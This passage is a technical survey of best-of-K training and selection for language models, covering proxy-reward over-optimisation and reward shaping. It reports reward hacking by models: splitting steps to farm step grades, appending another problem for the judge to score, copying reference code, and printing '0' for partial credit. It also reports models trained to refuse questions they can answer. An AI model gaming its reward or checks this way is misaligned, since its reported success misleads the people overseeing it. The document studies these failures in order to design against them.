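Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@K is useful for measuring exploration but unsuitable as a training objective. On any single prompt, best-of-K training only rescales the ordinary gradient, so it gives the model no new direction to explore. When the scaling factor is large, the samples rarely contain a right answer to learn from. There is also almost no signal when the model nearly always succeeds, because pass@K then exceeds pass@1 by only δ − δ^K, where δ is the model's small probability of failure. Yu concludes that drawing K samples for training is a waste of computation in that case.

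Barakat and colleagues dispute the claim that best-of-K training offers nothing new. They argue that the gradients point in the same direction on each prompt but can point in different directions once averaged over many prompts. The new direction may, however, lower pass@1.

Qu and colleagues' experiment shows that the lack of signal on unsolved prompts limits best-of-K training, but it limits ordinary training too. The weak signal on solved prompts gives harder prompts more influence, and a trainer who wants to improve single answers can lower K later. Best-of-K training also needs less computation than Yu suggests, since GRPO already draws a group of answers for every prompt.

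Yu's result also assumes 0-or-1 rewards and a fixed standard of correctness for each prompt. With graded rewards, best-of-K scoring can reverse the credit of a fairly good answer, as it did for program C. With a hidden target, it can favour a different mix of answers, as in the 0.75 / 0.25 case.

For the maths and coding tasks in most of these experiments, best-of-K training mainly changes how much weight each problem gets in training. Yu is right that it is not a way of searching for new solutions to a given problem. It can still be the right objective for someone who will draw K answers and can check them.

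### Did the answers become more varied?

For independent draws, pass@K depends only on how often the model solves each problem. It doesn't measure how many methods the right answers use, although researchers often treat a higher pass@K as evidence of more varied answers.

Two models can also have the same pass@1 but very different pass@K. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 50%. A model that solves every problem half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@8 is 99.6%. The second model solves more problems within eight samples because its success on each problem varies from sample to sample, but its correct answers to any one problem may still be identical.

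*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compares GRPO with fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, using school maths problems. The two methods could not be distinguished by pass@8 or pass@32, but GRPO's correct solutions were less varied in wording. Their share of distinct three-word sequences was 0.436, compared with about 0.51 for fine-tuning. This comparison is based on two runs per method.

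In Walder and Karkhanis's experiments, higher K led to higher entropy, meaning more randomness in the model's output, and the model found at least one solution to more of the training problems. Neither measure counts different solutions to the same problem. The main results of Takashiro and colleagues and of Barakat and colleagues are success rates, which don't show whether the solutions became more varied.

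Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring variety. On maze tasks, they measured what share of the model's wrong answers were different from one another. That share stayed about level under ordinary training and rose under best-of-K training. Counting only wrong answers keeps a less accurate model from looking more varied simply because it makes more mistakes. But a wider range of mistakes may not mean that the model knew more ways of solving a maze. On the puzzles, entropy fell to a low level under ordinary training but stayed higher under best-of-K training, where it rose again after about 200 steps.

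These results fit the theory for a single known reward, in which best-of-K training reduces variety more slowly but gives the model no incentive to find a second correct method. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) adds such an incentive by spreading probability more evenly over the correct answers. It reports higher pass@K, for up to 64 attempts, than Chen and colleagues' method and several others, and attributes this to the model keeping more of its correct solution paths. The pass@K curves alone can't confirm that explanation, though practising several methods on the training problems could plausibly help on new ones.

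*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) reports a diversity score alongside pass@K, based on how many word sequences the answers to a question share. This is better than inferring variety from success rates, but like counting three-word sequences, it measures wording, so two versions of the same proof can score as different and two different proofs can score as similar because they share most of their phrases.

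### What a user gets without a good selector

Barakat and colleagues point out that many applications still depend on pass@1, because there may be no time or money for several attempts, or no reliable way to check the answers. After Llama was trained on code with K = 8, a single random program from it was wrong 36.4% of the time, compared with 32.6% after ordinary training.

A selector that is better than chance recovers part of the gap between pass@1 and pass@16. To make up for the lower accuracy of single answers, it would have to recover at least the following share of that gap, assuming it works equally well for both versions of the model:

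| Model and task | Share of the gap needed for K = 8 to break even |
|---|---|
| Gemma, coding | 15% |
| Gemma, MATH | 21% |
| Llama, MATH | 33% |
| Llama, coding | 37% |

In the Codex experiments, ranking 100 programs by the model's own confidence recovered 17% of the corresponding gap. With a selector of that quality, training with K = 8 would improve Gemma's results by about 0.2 points on coding but lower them by about 0.3 points on MATH. Llama would lose about 1.2 points on MATH and 2.1 on coding.

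## When the reward is a flawed proxy

Most of the training experiments so far used rewards that a program could check, such as passing tests or matching a known answer. Essays, summaries and medical advice have no such check, so developers score them with a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what they want. This reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict people's preferences, or from another language model acting as a judge.

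Picking the candidate with the highest proxy score favours good answers, but also answers whose scores are too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bid usually overestimates the item's value.

### How much of the winning score is error

Suppose a candidate's true quality and the scorer's error are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score is their sum. Because quality and error have the same distribution, a candidate with a proxy score of s has, on average, a quality of s/2 and an error of s/2. This also holds for the highest-scoring candidate.

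| K | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true quality | Winner's error | True quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.34 |

At every K, half of the apparent gain is error. If the error had three times the variance of quality, three quarters of the gain would be error. The winning score overstates the answer's quality, but drawing more candidates still helps because the winner's true quality keeps rising with K.

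Picking the top score from more candidates can stop improving quality when very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows. Suppose quality still follows the bell curve, but the density of errors falls only as one over the fourth power of their size. A quality of 10 has a probability below one in 10^23, so nearly every candidate that scores 10 has a large error. Candidates with a high score s have an average quality of about 4/s, which is 0.4 for a score of 10 and 0.1 for a score of 40. When errors also followed a bell curve, candidates that scored 10 had an average quality of 5. Since the winning score grows with K, the winner among enough candidates is hardly better than a random draw. Khalaf and colleagues cite a result by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso that training can also fail this way, even with a KL penalty for drifting from the original model.

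### Why true quality can rise and then fall

Even small scoring errors can do damage if they are at the top of the scale. Suppose a scorer gives 0.8 to right answers and 0.2 to most wrong ones, but gives 1.0 to a few wrong answers with a feature it overrates, such as length. Each draw has a 20% chance of being right, a 79% chance of being an ordinary wrong answer and a 1% chance of being an overrated one. Best-of-K selection returns a right answer if the set contains at least one and no overrated answers, which has probability 0.99^K − 0.79^K.

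| K | 1 | 4 | 14 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average proxy score of the selected answer | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Chance that the selected answer is right | 20% | 57% | 83% | 53% | 8% |

Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation: the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Whether more draws raise or lower true quality depends on how average true quality changes with an answer's percentile by proxy score. Picking the higher-scoring of two draws beats taking a single draw exactly when true quality and percentile are positively correlated across all possible answers. With many draws, the selected answer almost always comes from the top percentiles, so true quality eventually falls if the highest-scoring answers are worse than those just below them. In the bell-curve case, average quality keeps rising with percentile, so adding draws never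 lowers it.

True quality can change direction more than once as K grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it changes direction at most once for any bounded measure of quality. If the right answers are those between the 50th and 70th percentiles of the proxy score and those between the 99th and 99.9th, the chance of selecting one peaks at 26% for K = 2, falls to 11% for K = 10, climbs to 70% near K = 255 and falls again. The theorem holds if average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, which may well be typical. Otherwise, someone who stops raising K at the first drop in quality could miss a much higher peak.

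### Soft best-of-n and HedgeTune

One way to limit the damage is to rely less on the ranking. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing a set of candidates and picking each with probability equal to its softmax weight, so that one is returned. With programs A to D and τ = 0.5, this rule returns program D 54% of the time.

As the number of candidates grows, the distribution of selected answers approaches a fixed one, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/τ) and rescaled. Extra candidates therefore strengthen the selection for high scores only up to a limit. In the example with overrated answers, τ = 0.15 gives a right answer about 79% of the time when the set is very large, compared with 83% for best-of-14 and 8% for best-of-256.

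Convergence to that distribution can be slow. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the remaining KL divergence with n candidates is at most sinh²(1/(2τ))/n. At τ = 0.5, this bound is 0.09 with 16 candidates, but at τ = 0.1 the same bound requires about 64,000.

Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune chooses the temperature for soft best-of-n, or the number of candidates for ordinary best-of-n. "Hedge" here means limiting trust in the proxy score, not spreading guesses over several possible right answers. The method needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and looks for the setting where the slope of average true quality is zero. For soft best-of-n, this is the temperature at which the selected answers' true quality is uncorrelated with their proxy-score percentile.

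Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true scores for the top few percent. When this affected 5% of the answers, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once there were about 50 or more candidates. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on preference data with 25% noise in the labels. Tuning the temperature again reached the peak true reward and avoided the decline that came with more candidates. When a proxy was always at odds with the true reward, the best setting gave it no weight.

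Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, treat HedgeTune as essentially a special case of a method that can also give a scorer negative weight. They tested the broader method on multiple-choice questions about images, using 200 labelled examples to set the weights. When the scorer picked the right option less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for random guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight, so a high score counted against an option, and this improved accuracy.

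In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) use bounds on the loss of true reward to explain why a higher temperature can help. The bound for ordinary best-of-N depends on the scorer's largest error, while the bound for soft best-of-N depends on an average error that gives large errors less weight at higher temperatures. They also used a weak reward model to select answers to unsafe prompts. When best-of-N used many candidates, harmlessness, as rated by a language-model judge, fell, but it fell less with soft best-of-N. The effect was small, with all scores between about 0.48 and 0.52.

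### Best-of-Tails and pessimism

A single temperature may not suit every prompt. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust the selection rule for each prompt using its candidates' proxy scores. They scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that the chance of scoring within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). When κ = 0.2, one answer in 100,000 scores above 0.9; when κ = 5, 63% do. They call the tail heavy when κ is large, which here means that many answers score near the top rather than that a few have enormous errors.

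When κ is small, Best-of-Tails uses softmax weights to emphasise rare high scores. As κ grows, it moves towards weights that rise linearly with the score, a cautious approach from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). At a temperature of 0.1, a score of 1 gets 148 times the weight of a score of 0.5 under softmax, and 1.8 times the weight under the linear scheme.

Hsu and colleagues tested the rules with up to 1,024 candidates on school maths, competition maths and multiple-choice questions, using three language models and four reward models. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically lost accuracy in large sets, and the linear rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peak accuracy than the linear rule and avoided the losses in large sets.

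However, κ depends only on the proxy scores, which can't show whether the high-scoring answers are good. An easy question, where most draws are correct, can have the same κ as a question where the scorer overrates most of the wrong answers. Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimate of κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 candidates.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) assumes that a reward model is less reliable on unusual answers than on typical ones. The method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the sampler, and uses the network's prediction error to measure how unusual a new answer is. It then subtracts a multiple of this error from the proxy score. CURIO instead used prediction error as a bonus for exploration.

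The test of this "pessimism" used a three-billion-parameter Llama model, with the small network trained only on school maths problems (GSM8K). The table gives the peak accuracy over all set sizes and the accuracy with 512 candidates, in percent.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Pessimism only | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
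| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

The 15.5% improvement on GSM8K that Yu and colleagues highlight is relative, and it compares their method's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at 512 candidates. The gain is 9.6 percentage points when both use 512 candidates, and 3.3 points when both are measured at their peaks.

On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model worked best. The penalty may also act partly as a format check. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the required final line first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Preferring familiar answers helps when most mistakes are odd, but it would also penalize a right answer that used an unusual method.

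### A partial defence of best-of-N

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that best-of-N, judged by win rate, is better than earlier theory implied. In their main setting, win rate is the chance that the selected answer is better than a single draw from the same sampler, with ties counting half. They assume that the proxy and the true reward rarely disagree about which of two typical answers is better. In the example with overrated answers, their disagreement measure ε is only 0.012.

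Up to constants, the win rate of best-of-N falls behind that of any other way of answering by at most N × ε × log(1/ε) plus a term for how hard it is to find answers as good as the competitor's in N draws. The first term grows with N because selection exploits more of the scorer's mistakes, while the second shrinks. With the best choice of N, no other selection rule improves on the worst-case guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor.

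*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* had found best-of-N suboptimal for expected true reward. Both results can hold because a disastrous answer and a slightly disappointing one each count as one loss in a win rate. When rewards are 0 or 1, all failures are equally bad, and a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal in both papers. The defence of best-of-N is therefore weakest where a rare answer can do serious harm.

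Even when measured by win rate, best-of-N gets worse if N is too large. Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the top 1/M of the candidates, which removes this problem. In the example with overrated answers, the top fifth of a very large set has 19 right answers for every overrated one, so M = 5 gives a right answer 95% of the time. M still needs tuning, because M = 50 would give an overrated answer half the time.

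### Training on a flawed reward

Selection doesn't change the sampler, so overrated answers remain 1% of its draws, but training makes them more common. The table shows the credit each kind of answer in the example gets under expected improvement, relative to an ordinary wrong answer.

| K | Overrated answer | Right answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 1.7 |
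| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 11 |

With K = 16, a right answer gets almost no credit, because the other 15 samples usually include one already, but an overrated answer still outscores them all. Ordinary training would also settle on the overrated answer, since it has the highest expected reward, but best-of-K training favours it more strongly from the start.

Softmax weights carry the same risk. Strong weighting can make a rare top-scoring answer more common in cases where ordinary training would make it rarer, so ordinary training is safer in those cases if the top score comes from a scoring error.

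No published experiment appears to train on the best-of-K score of a single exploitable reward and track true quality as K rises. Walder and Karkhanis designed their method for tasks where a program can verify the answer. GX-Chen and colleagues included mistaken judges in one ROSA experiment, but ROSA averages over a distribution of rewards. The SoftmaxGRPO runs that rewarded similarity to a reference answer come closer, and they had higher true accuracy than GRPO, but similarity to a correct answer may be harder to exploit than a judge's opinion.

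*InfAlign* (2024) trains a model for use with best-of-N and a learned reward model. It converts reward-model scores to percentiles among the original model's answers, transforms the percentiles to suit the selection rule, and then applies reinforcement learning. Percentiles remove differences in scale between prompts but preserve the ranking, so an overrated answer that ranked first still ranks first.

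Models can exploit a flawed reward even in ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for the format of its answers increased its reward 4.7-fold but its accuracy only 1.1-fold. *Kevin* (2025) describes small models that were supposed to write fast GPU programs but often copied or called the reference implementation instead. When a model couldn't solve a problem itself, these answers were probably the only ones with a positive reward, so normalising the advantages reinforced them strongly. The researchers switched to a stronger model and gave zero reward to programs that used the reference library's functions.

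Best-of-K training would probably make reward hacking worse, because it gives extra weight to prompts where few answers earn a reward, even if all of those answers earn it by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

A judge can look accurate before training and still be unsafe to train on. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a judge that scores good answers correctly but overrates a rare group of bad ones. They assume that training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(βr), where r is the judge's score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose bad answers make up 0.1% of the original model's output and the judge gives them +1 when they should get −1, while good answers correctly get 0. The judge's mean squared error is only 0.004, but training with β = 10 raises the share of bad answers to 96%.

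Having experts label a larger number of typical answers is an inefficient way to find such errors. Suppose there are 100 different bad answers, each label corrects only the answer it belongs to, and the tolerance for failure is 5%. Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem implies that 71,000 labels on the original model's answers would still leave about a dozen bad ones uncorrected. Their "envelope sampling" needs about 1,500 labels because it instead picks answers that the model might produce after training, with extra weight on the less likely ones. In experiments on clinical notes and flattery, correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with labels on the original model's answers did not.

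### Harmful misses that the maximum ignores

A wrong answer, such as a program that deletes a user's files, can be harmful as well as useless. Even if the scorer penalises the harm, the penalty doesn't change the maximum score when another answer in the set scores higher.

Suppose a sampler can use a cautious method, which is right 10% of the time and never harmful, or a risky one, which is right 20% of the time and harmful 5% of the time. Right answers earn 1 and all others, including harmful ones, earn 0. With eight draws, the cautious method scores 0.57 on average and the risky one 0.83, so best-of-8 scoring favours using the risky method on every draw. However, 34% of the sets drawn that way contain a harmful answer.

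A designer could respond in several ways:

- An average penalty subtracts a multiple of the share of harmful candidates from the best-of-K score. The multiple is 5 in this example.
- A floor gives the set a score of zero if its worst candidate is harmful.
- A veto discards harmful candidates and scores the best of the rest.

The table shows how often the best sampler would use the risky method under each rule.

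| Rule | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K, with or without a veto | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average penalty | 45% | 53% | 16% |
| Floor | 100% | 42% | 0% |

Under the average penalty, a harmful candidate lowers the set's reward by the same amount whatever else is in the set. Training can subtract that amount from the candidate's own credit, which avoids punishing the others. But if every candidate does its own harm, for example when each program runs on a real system, the total harm grows with K. The penalty should then use the number of harmful candidates instead of their share.

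The floor gets stricter as K grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain at least one harmful answer. Like the maximum, it is insensitive to some differences between sets, since a second harmful candidate adds no penalty once the set contains one. A single harmful candidate also removes the reward from every good answer in the set, which makes the training signal noisier.

The veto turns a harmful answer into an ordinary miss, so it doesn't discourage the risky method at all. The veto is enough if the detector is reliable and answers do harm only when they reach the user. If the detector catches 90% of harmful answers and the scorer ranks the rest at the top, a harmful answer reaches the user in 3.9% of sets of eight and 27% of sets of 64. Choosing at random from the top fifth of the remaining candidates, as Sriraman and Block's rule would, keeps this chance below 3% for large sets,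 because no answer becomes more than about five times as likely as it was before selection.

A penalty during training and a veto during deployment can work together, but they should use different detectors. A sampler trained to avoid a detector's penalty may learn to give harmful answers that the detector misses, and a veto based on the same detector would also miss them.

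## Reward-shaping failures and what set scoring does to them

When complete success is so rare that a model seldom earns any reward, designers add bonuses for progress or penalties for mistakes. This is called reward shaping, and it can also introduce flaws. In documented cases, models have responded by doing nothing, settling for partial credit, or collecting bonuses instead of finishing the task. Best-of-K scoring reduces the first two problems, but not the third if the bonuses are worth more than success.

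### Penalties that end in inaction

The earlier abstention experiments showed that a penalty for wrong answers can stop a model from answering questions it knows. *KARL* reports that a seven-billion-parameter model trained with such a penalty abstained on 83% of general-knowledge questions and got only 11.9% right. The same model got 23.0% right before any training, and 37.0% after training in which an abstention earned no more than a wrong answer.

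Training can quickly teach a model to refuse questions that it can answer. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a mix of trivia questions that it usually got right and questions that it usually got wrong. It had to choose between answering and refusing before it wrote anything else. On 500 test questions that it could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, which shows that those questions had caused the collapse. The average reward rises towards zero during such a collapse, which looks like progress.

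A model that has almost stopped answering recovers slowly. If g is the probability of answering and training adjusts its log-odds, the reward gradient contains the factor g(1 − g), which is close to zero when the model almost never answers. The gradient of the usual penalty for drifting from the original model contains the same factor, so the penalty also has little effect when it is most needed. One run with a larger model did recover, but only after about 6,000 steps.

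Best-of-K scoring removes the incentive to abstain on every sample. In the earlier example, where guesses are right 20% of the time, the model never guesses at g = 0. At that point, the best-of-4 score rises with g at a rate of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, while the mean falls at a rate of 2.2. When the model abstains almost every time, training on even hard prompts pushes a shared decision rule towards answering.

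Set scoring also changes the credits within a group. If a group contains two wrong answers and two abstentions, GRPO gives each abstention +1 and each wrong answer −1. Under marginal contributions with K = 4, all four credits are zero, because removing any one sample leaves the maximum unchanged. The push towards abstaining therefore disappears once a set contains two abstentions.

Set scoring helps prevent a collapse more than it helps reverse one, because when the probability of answering is 0.008, only 12% of groups of 16 samples contain any answer.

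*KARL*'s own remedy also bases the reward for abstaining on the whole group. An abstention earns −1 if any answer in the group is right and +1 if none is. In an early stage of training, some prompts also use a reward that gives abstentions and wrong answers the same score, so that the model doesn't stop answering before it has improved. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way got 42.7% of the questions right and 16.7% wrong, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the fixed penalty.

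*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* instead makes the model answer every training question and report its confidence, and applies the abstention threshold only when the model is in use. The training reward combines correctness with a score for accurate confidence. With the confidence score alone, a model that is right with probability q and honestly reports q would average 1 − q(1 − q), which is 0.79 when q = 0.3 and 1 when q = 0. The model could therefore gain by getting hard questions reliably wrong and reporting zero confidence, which would be another shaping failure. Giving correctness twice the weight of the confidence score removes that incentive.

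### Settling for partial credit

In *Agnostics* (2025), a four-billion-parameter model was trained to program in Lua. It received a reward of 1 for passing all the tests and partial credit of 0.2 for a program that ran without crashing but gave a wrong output. The model began to write programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed text such as "0", often describing them as drafts. On held-out problems from the same source, two models trained this way solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for a model trained without partial credit. They also did worse on a second benchmark, at 18.6% and 20.2% compared with 23.0%, but other runs without partial credit scored as low as 19.4% there.

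Printing "0" can be the best policy under mean scoring if serious attempts often crash. Suppose a correct program earns 1, one that runs but gives a wrong output earns 0.2, and one that crashes earns 0. If a serious attempt succeeds 10% of the time, gives a wrong output 40% of the time and crashes 50% of the time, it earns 0.18 on average, less than the 0.2 that printing "0" always earns. With best-of-2 scoring, the sampler should make a serious attempt every time.

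The incentive is harder to remove if partial credit is worth more. Suppose a safe answer always earns 0.5 and a risky one earns 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Under the mean, the sampler should always play safe. If it takes the risk with probability x, its best-of-K score is

score = 1 − 0.5(1 − 0.2x)^K − 0.5(0.8x)^K,

which is highest at x = 1/[0.2 + 0.8 × 4^(1/(K−1))] for K of at least two.

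| K | Best share of risky answers | Best-of-K score | Sets with a full success | Sets with a full success if every answer is risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.50 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 29% | 0.53 | 11% | 36% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.68 | 44% | 59% |
| 8 | 85% | 0.86 | 78% | 83% |
| 16 | 93% | 0.98 | 96% | 97% |

Partial credit still reduces the rate of full success under best-of-4 scoring. If only full success counted, the sampler would always give the risky answer and succeed in 59% of sets instead of 44%. The signal also weakens when success is rare. If the risky answer succeeds only 1% of the time, the best sampler for K = 4 still uses it on 22% of draws, but this raises the score by only 0.003.

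A sampler can get stuck on answers that earn partial credit even when full success has a higher expected reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simple class of policies that ordinary training can keep probability concentrated on a mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time if that answer starts out more likely than the best one. They conclude that rewarding partly correct answers can slow learning if the model is noticeably more likely to produce them than fully correct ones. Giving those answers zero reward can then speed up learning, even though it is an error in the reward.

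The earlier sampler gives the best answer 1% of the time and a fairly good one 90% of the time. Suppose the fairly good answer is half right and earns 0.5. One small step of ordinary training then lowers the right answer's probability by 2.3%, on the same scale as before. Without partial credit, ordinary training raises it by 1.8%. With partial credit and best-of-4 training, it rises by 3.5%, because a half-right answer adds almost nothing to a set that nearly always contains another one. Best-of-K scoring can therefore have some of the effect of removing partial credit, while still rewarding a half-right answer when the rest of the set is useless.

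Partial credit doesn't always invite shortcuts. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) rewarded programs according to the largest inputs they could handle, with a sixth of the full reward for passing all the tests on the smallest inputs. A program that prints "0" would probably earn nothing, because even that first step requires solving the problem on small inputs. The scheme made the reward smoother but didn't raise the final solve rate. In Bagirov and colleagues' experiment, rewarding the share of tests passed raised accuracy.

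### Bonuses worth more than finishing

The oldest well-known case is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal.

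*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a simple example. Each step costs 1, each step forward earns a bonus of 3, and the final step to the goal earns 100. Riding straight to the goal earns 106. A step forward followed by a step back earns 1, so an agent that goes back and forth for 1,000 steps earns 500 without reaching the goal.

Best-of-K scoring makes this worse. If one attempt in a set earns 500 by going back and forth, an attempt that reaches the goal adds nothing to the set's score. Even if a sampler went back and forth in only 5% of its attempts, 56% of sets of 16 would include such an attempt, and training would reinforce it. If the time limit were 100 steps, going back and forth would earn only 50. That would be partial credit, and one attempt that reached the goal would make it irrelevant to the set's score.

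OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues classify the targets as a badly designed shaping reward, but OpenAI describes them as part of the game's own scoring, which did not directly reward progress around the course. Either way, the circling boat had the highest score, so taking the maximum over many attempts would select it.

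Language models have found similar ways to collect rewards. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a scoring model graded solutions and, in some versions, each of their steps. When the average step grade made up 40% of the reward, models split simple operations into many tiny steps to raise the share graded correct. When the formula instead divided the reward by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into one step. Models also learned to append a different problem, which the scoring model graded instead of the assigned one, so they got a perfect score despite completely failing the assigned problem.

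Best-of-K scoring would affect these cases differently. If the other 60% of the reward depends on solving the problem, a failed solution with perfect step grades gets at most 0.4, so one good solution in the set outranks it. But the appended problem already earns the top score, so no correct solution can outrank it.

Even a small bonus can dominate training if the model earns it on top of success. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong and earn 0, 78% are right and earn 1, and 2% are right but padded with extra steps and earn 1.1. Ordinary training rewards a padded answer only slightly more than a plain right one. With K = 8, expected improvement gives the padded answer about 6,800 times as much credit, for the same reason it favoured overrated answers in the earlier example.

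One remedy is to change how the step rewards within an attempt are combined. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that summing the rewards of individual steps is a main cause of this kind of exploitation, and that using the minimum of the future rewards greatly reduces it. Adding steps can't raise the minimum the way it can raise the sum. A designer could score each attempt by its weakest step and still score the set by its best attempt.

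Another remedy is to keep the bonuses out of the agent's control. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives failed programs −10 plus 0.1 for each expected progress message they print, such as one confirming that the data has loaded. Programs that finish generally earn between −1 and 1. A separate copy of the language model inserts the messages, because the agent could otherwise print them without doing the work. Under best-of-K scoring, the messages don't matter once any program in the set finishes. If none does, the set's score depends on the most expected messages any one program printed, so the incentive to collect them would return on the hardest tasks.

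### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that avoids such loops. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, its potential, and let γ be the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. Shaping is potential-based if moving from state s to state s′ adds

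F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues prove that adding F never changes which policies are optimal. They also prove that any other added reward can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, so such a reward is safe only with further assumptions.

In the bicycle example, the four positions before the goal could have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with γ = 1. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3, so going back and forth earns no net bonus.

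The total effect on an attempt of T steps follows from adding up the discounted bonuses. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

If the final potential is zero, shaping changes an attempt's return by −Φ(s_0), whatever happens in between. When K attempts start from the same state, all their returns shift by the same constant c = −Φ(s_0), and so does their maximum. The factor exp(c/τ) cancels in the softmax weights, so the softmax-weighted average also shifts by c. The log-mean-exp score shifts by c too, so the guarantee holds for all three set scores. It still holds if the starting potential differs between prompts, because the sampler doesn't choose its prompt.

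The same calculation shows that potential-based shaping is useless when training credits a whole answer with its total return, as GRPO does, because subtracting a baseline removes c and leaves every advantage unchanged. Shaping can help only a learner that estimates the value of individual steps. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that such a learner makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping rewards or starts with the potentials as its estimates of future reward. A good potential is therefore a good initial estimate of future reward, and Klassen notes that the ideal potential is each state's true value under the best policy.

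### When the shifts are unequal

Suppose an agent edits a program in several steps, and the potential is the share of tests the current program passes. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the attempt cancels the progress bonuses. If the designer forgets to do this, or a time limit stops the attempt early, the agent keeps the bonuses. A final program that passes six of ten tests then earns an extra 0.6, which is ordinary partial credit.

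When attempts start from different points, shaping can make a set score favor the worse one. Suppose one attempt starts from a program that passes six tests and ends with a return of 0.9, while another starts from a program that passes one test and ends with 0.5. With zero final potentials, the shaped returns are 0.3 and 0.4, so the maximum selects the worse attempt. The mean doesn't have this problem if the sampler doesn't choose where it starts, because shaping then shifts the average return by the same amount for every policy. Methods such as TTT-Discover start attempts from different earlier solutions, so a designer who adds shaping to them should compare attempts by their unshaped returns.

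Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the work of Ng and colleagues to the full set of reward transformations with this property. Scoring by the maximum preserves the optimal policies under rescaling too, since doubling every reward doubles the best one. The softmax scores do not preserve them if the temperature τ stays fixed, because multiplying the rewards by *a* has the same effect on the weights as dividing τ by *a*. With τ = 0.5, program D's weight among the original four programs is 54% if the reward is the share of tests passed, but 99.97% if it is the number of tests passed.

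Such a change of units can reverse the best policy. In the example with a safe 0.5 and a 20% chance of 1, the log-mean-exp score for a very large set favours the risk when

0.2 exp(1/τ) + 0.8 > exp(0.5/τ),

which holds for τ below 0.36. With τ = 1, the sampler should always play safe. If the designer measures the same rewards on a scale from 0 to 10, the threshold becomes 3.6 and the sampler should always take the risk. The designer has to rescale τ together with the rewards, or set it from their spread, as TTT-Discover does.

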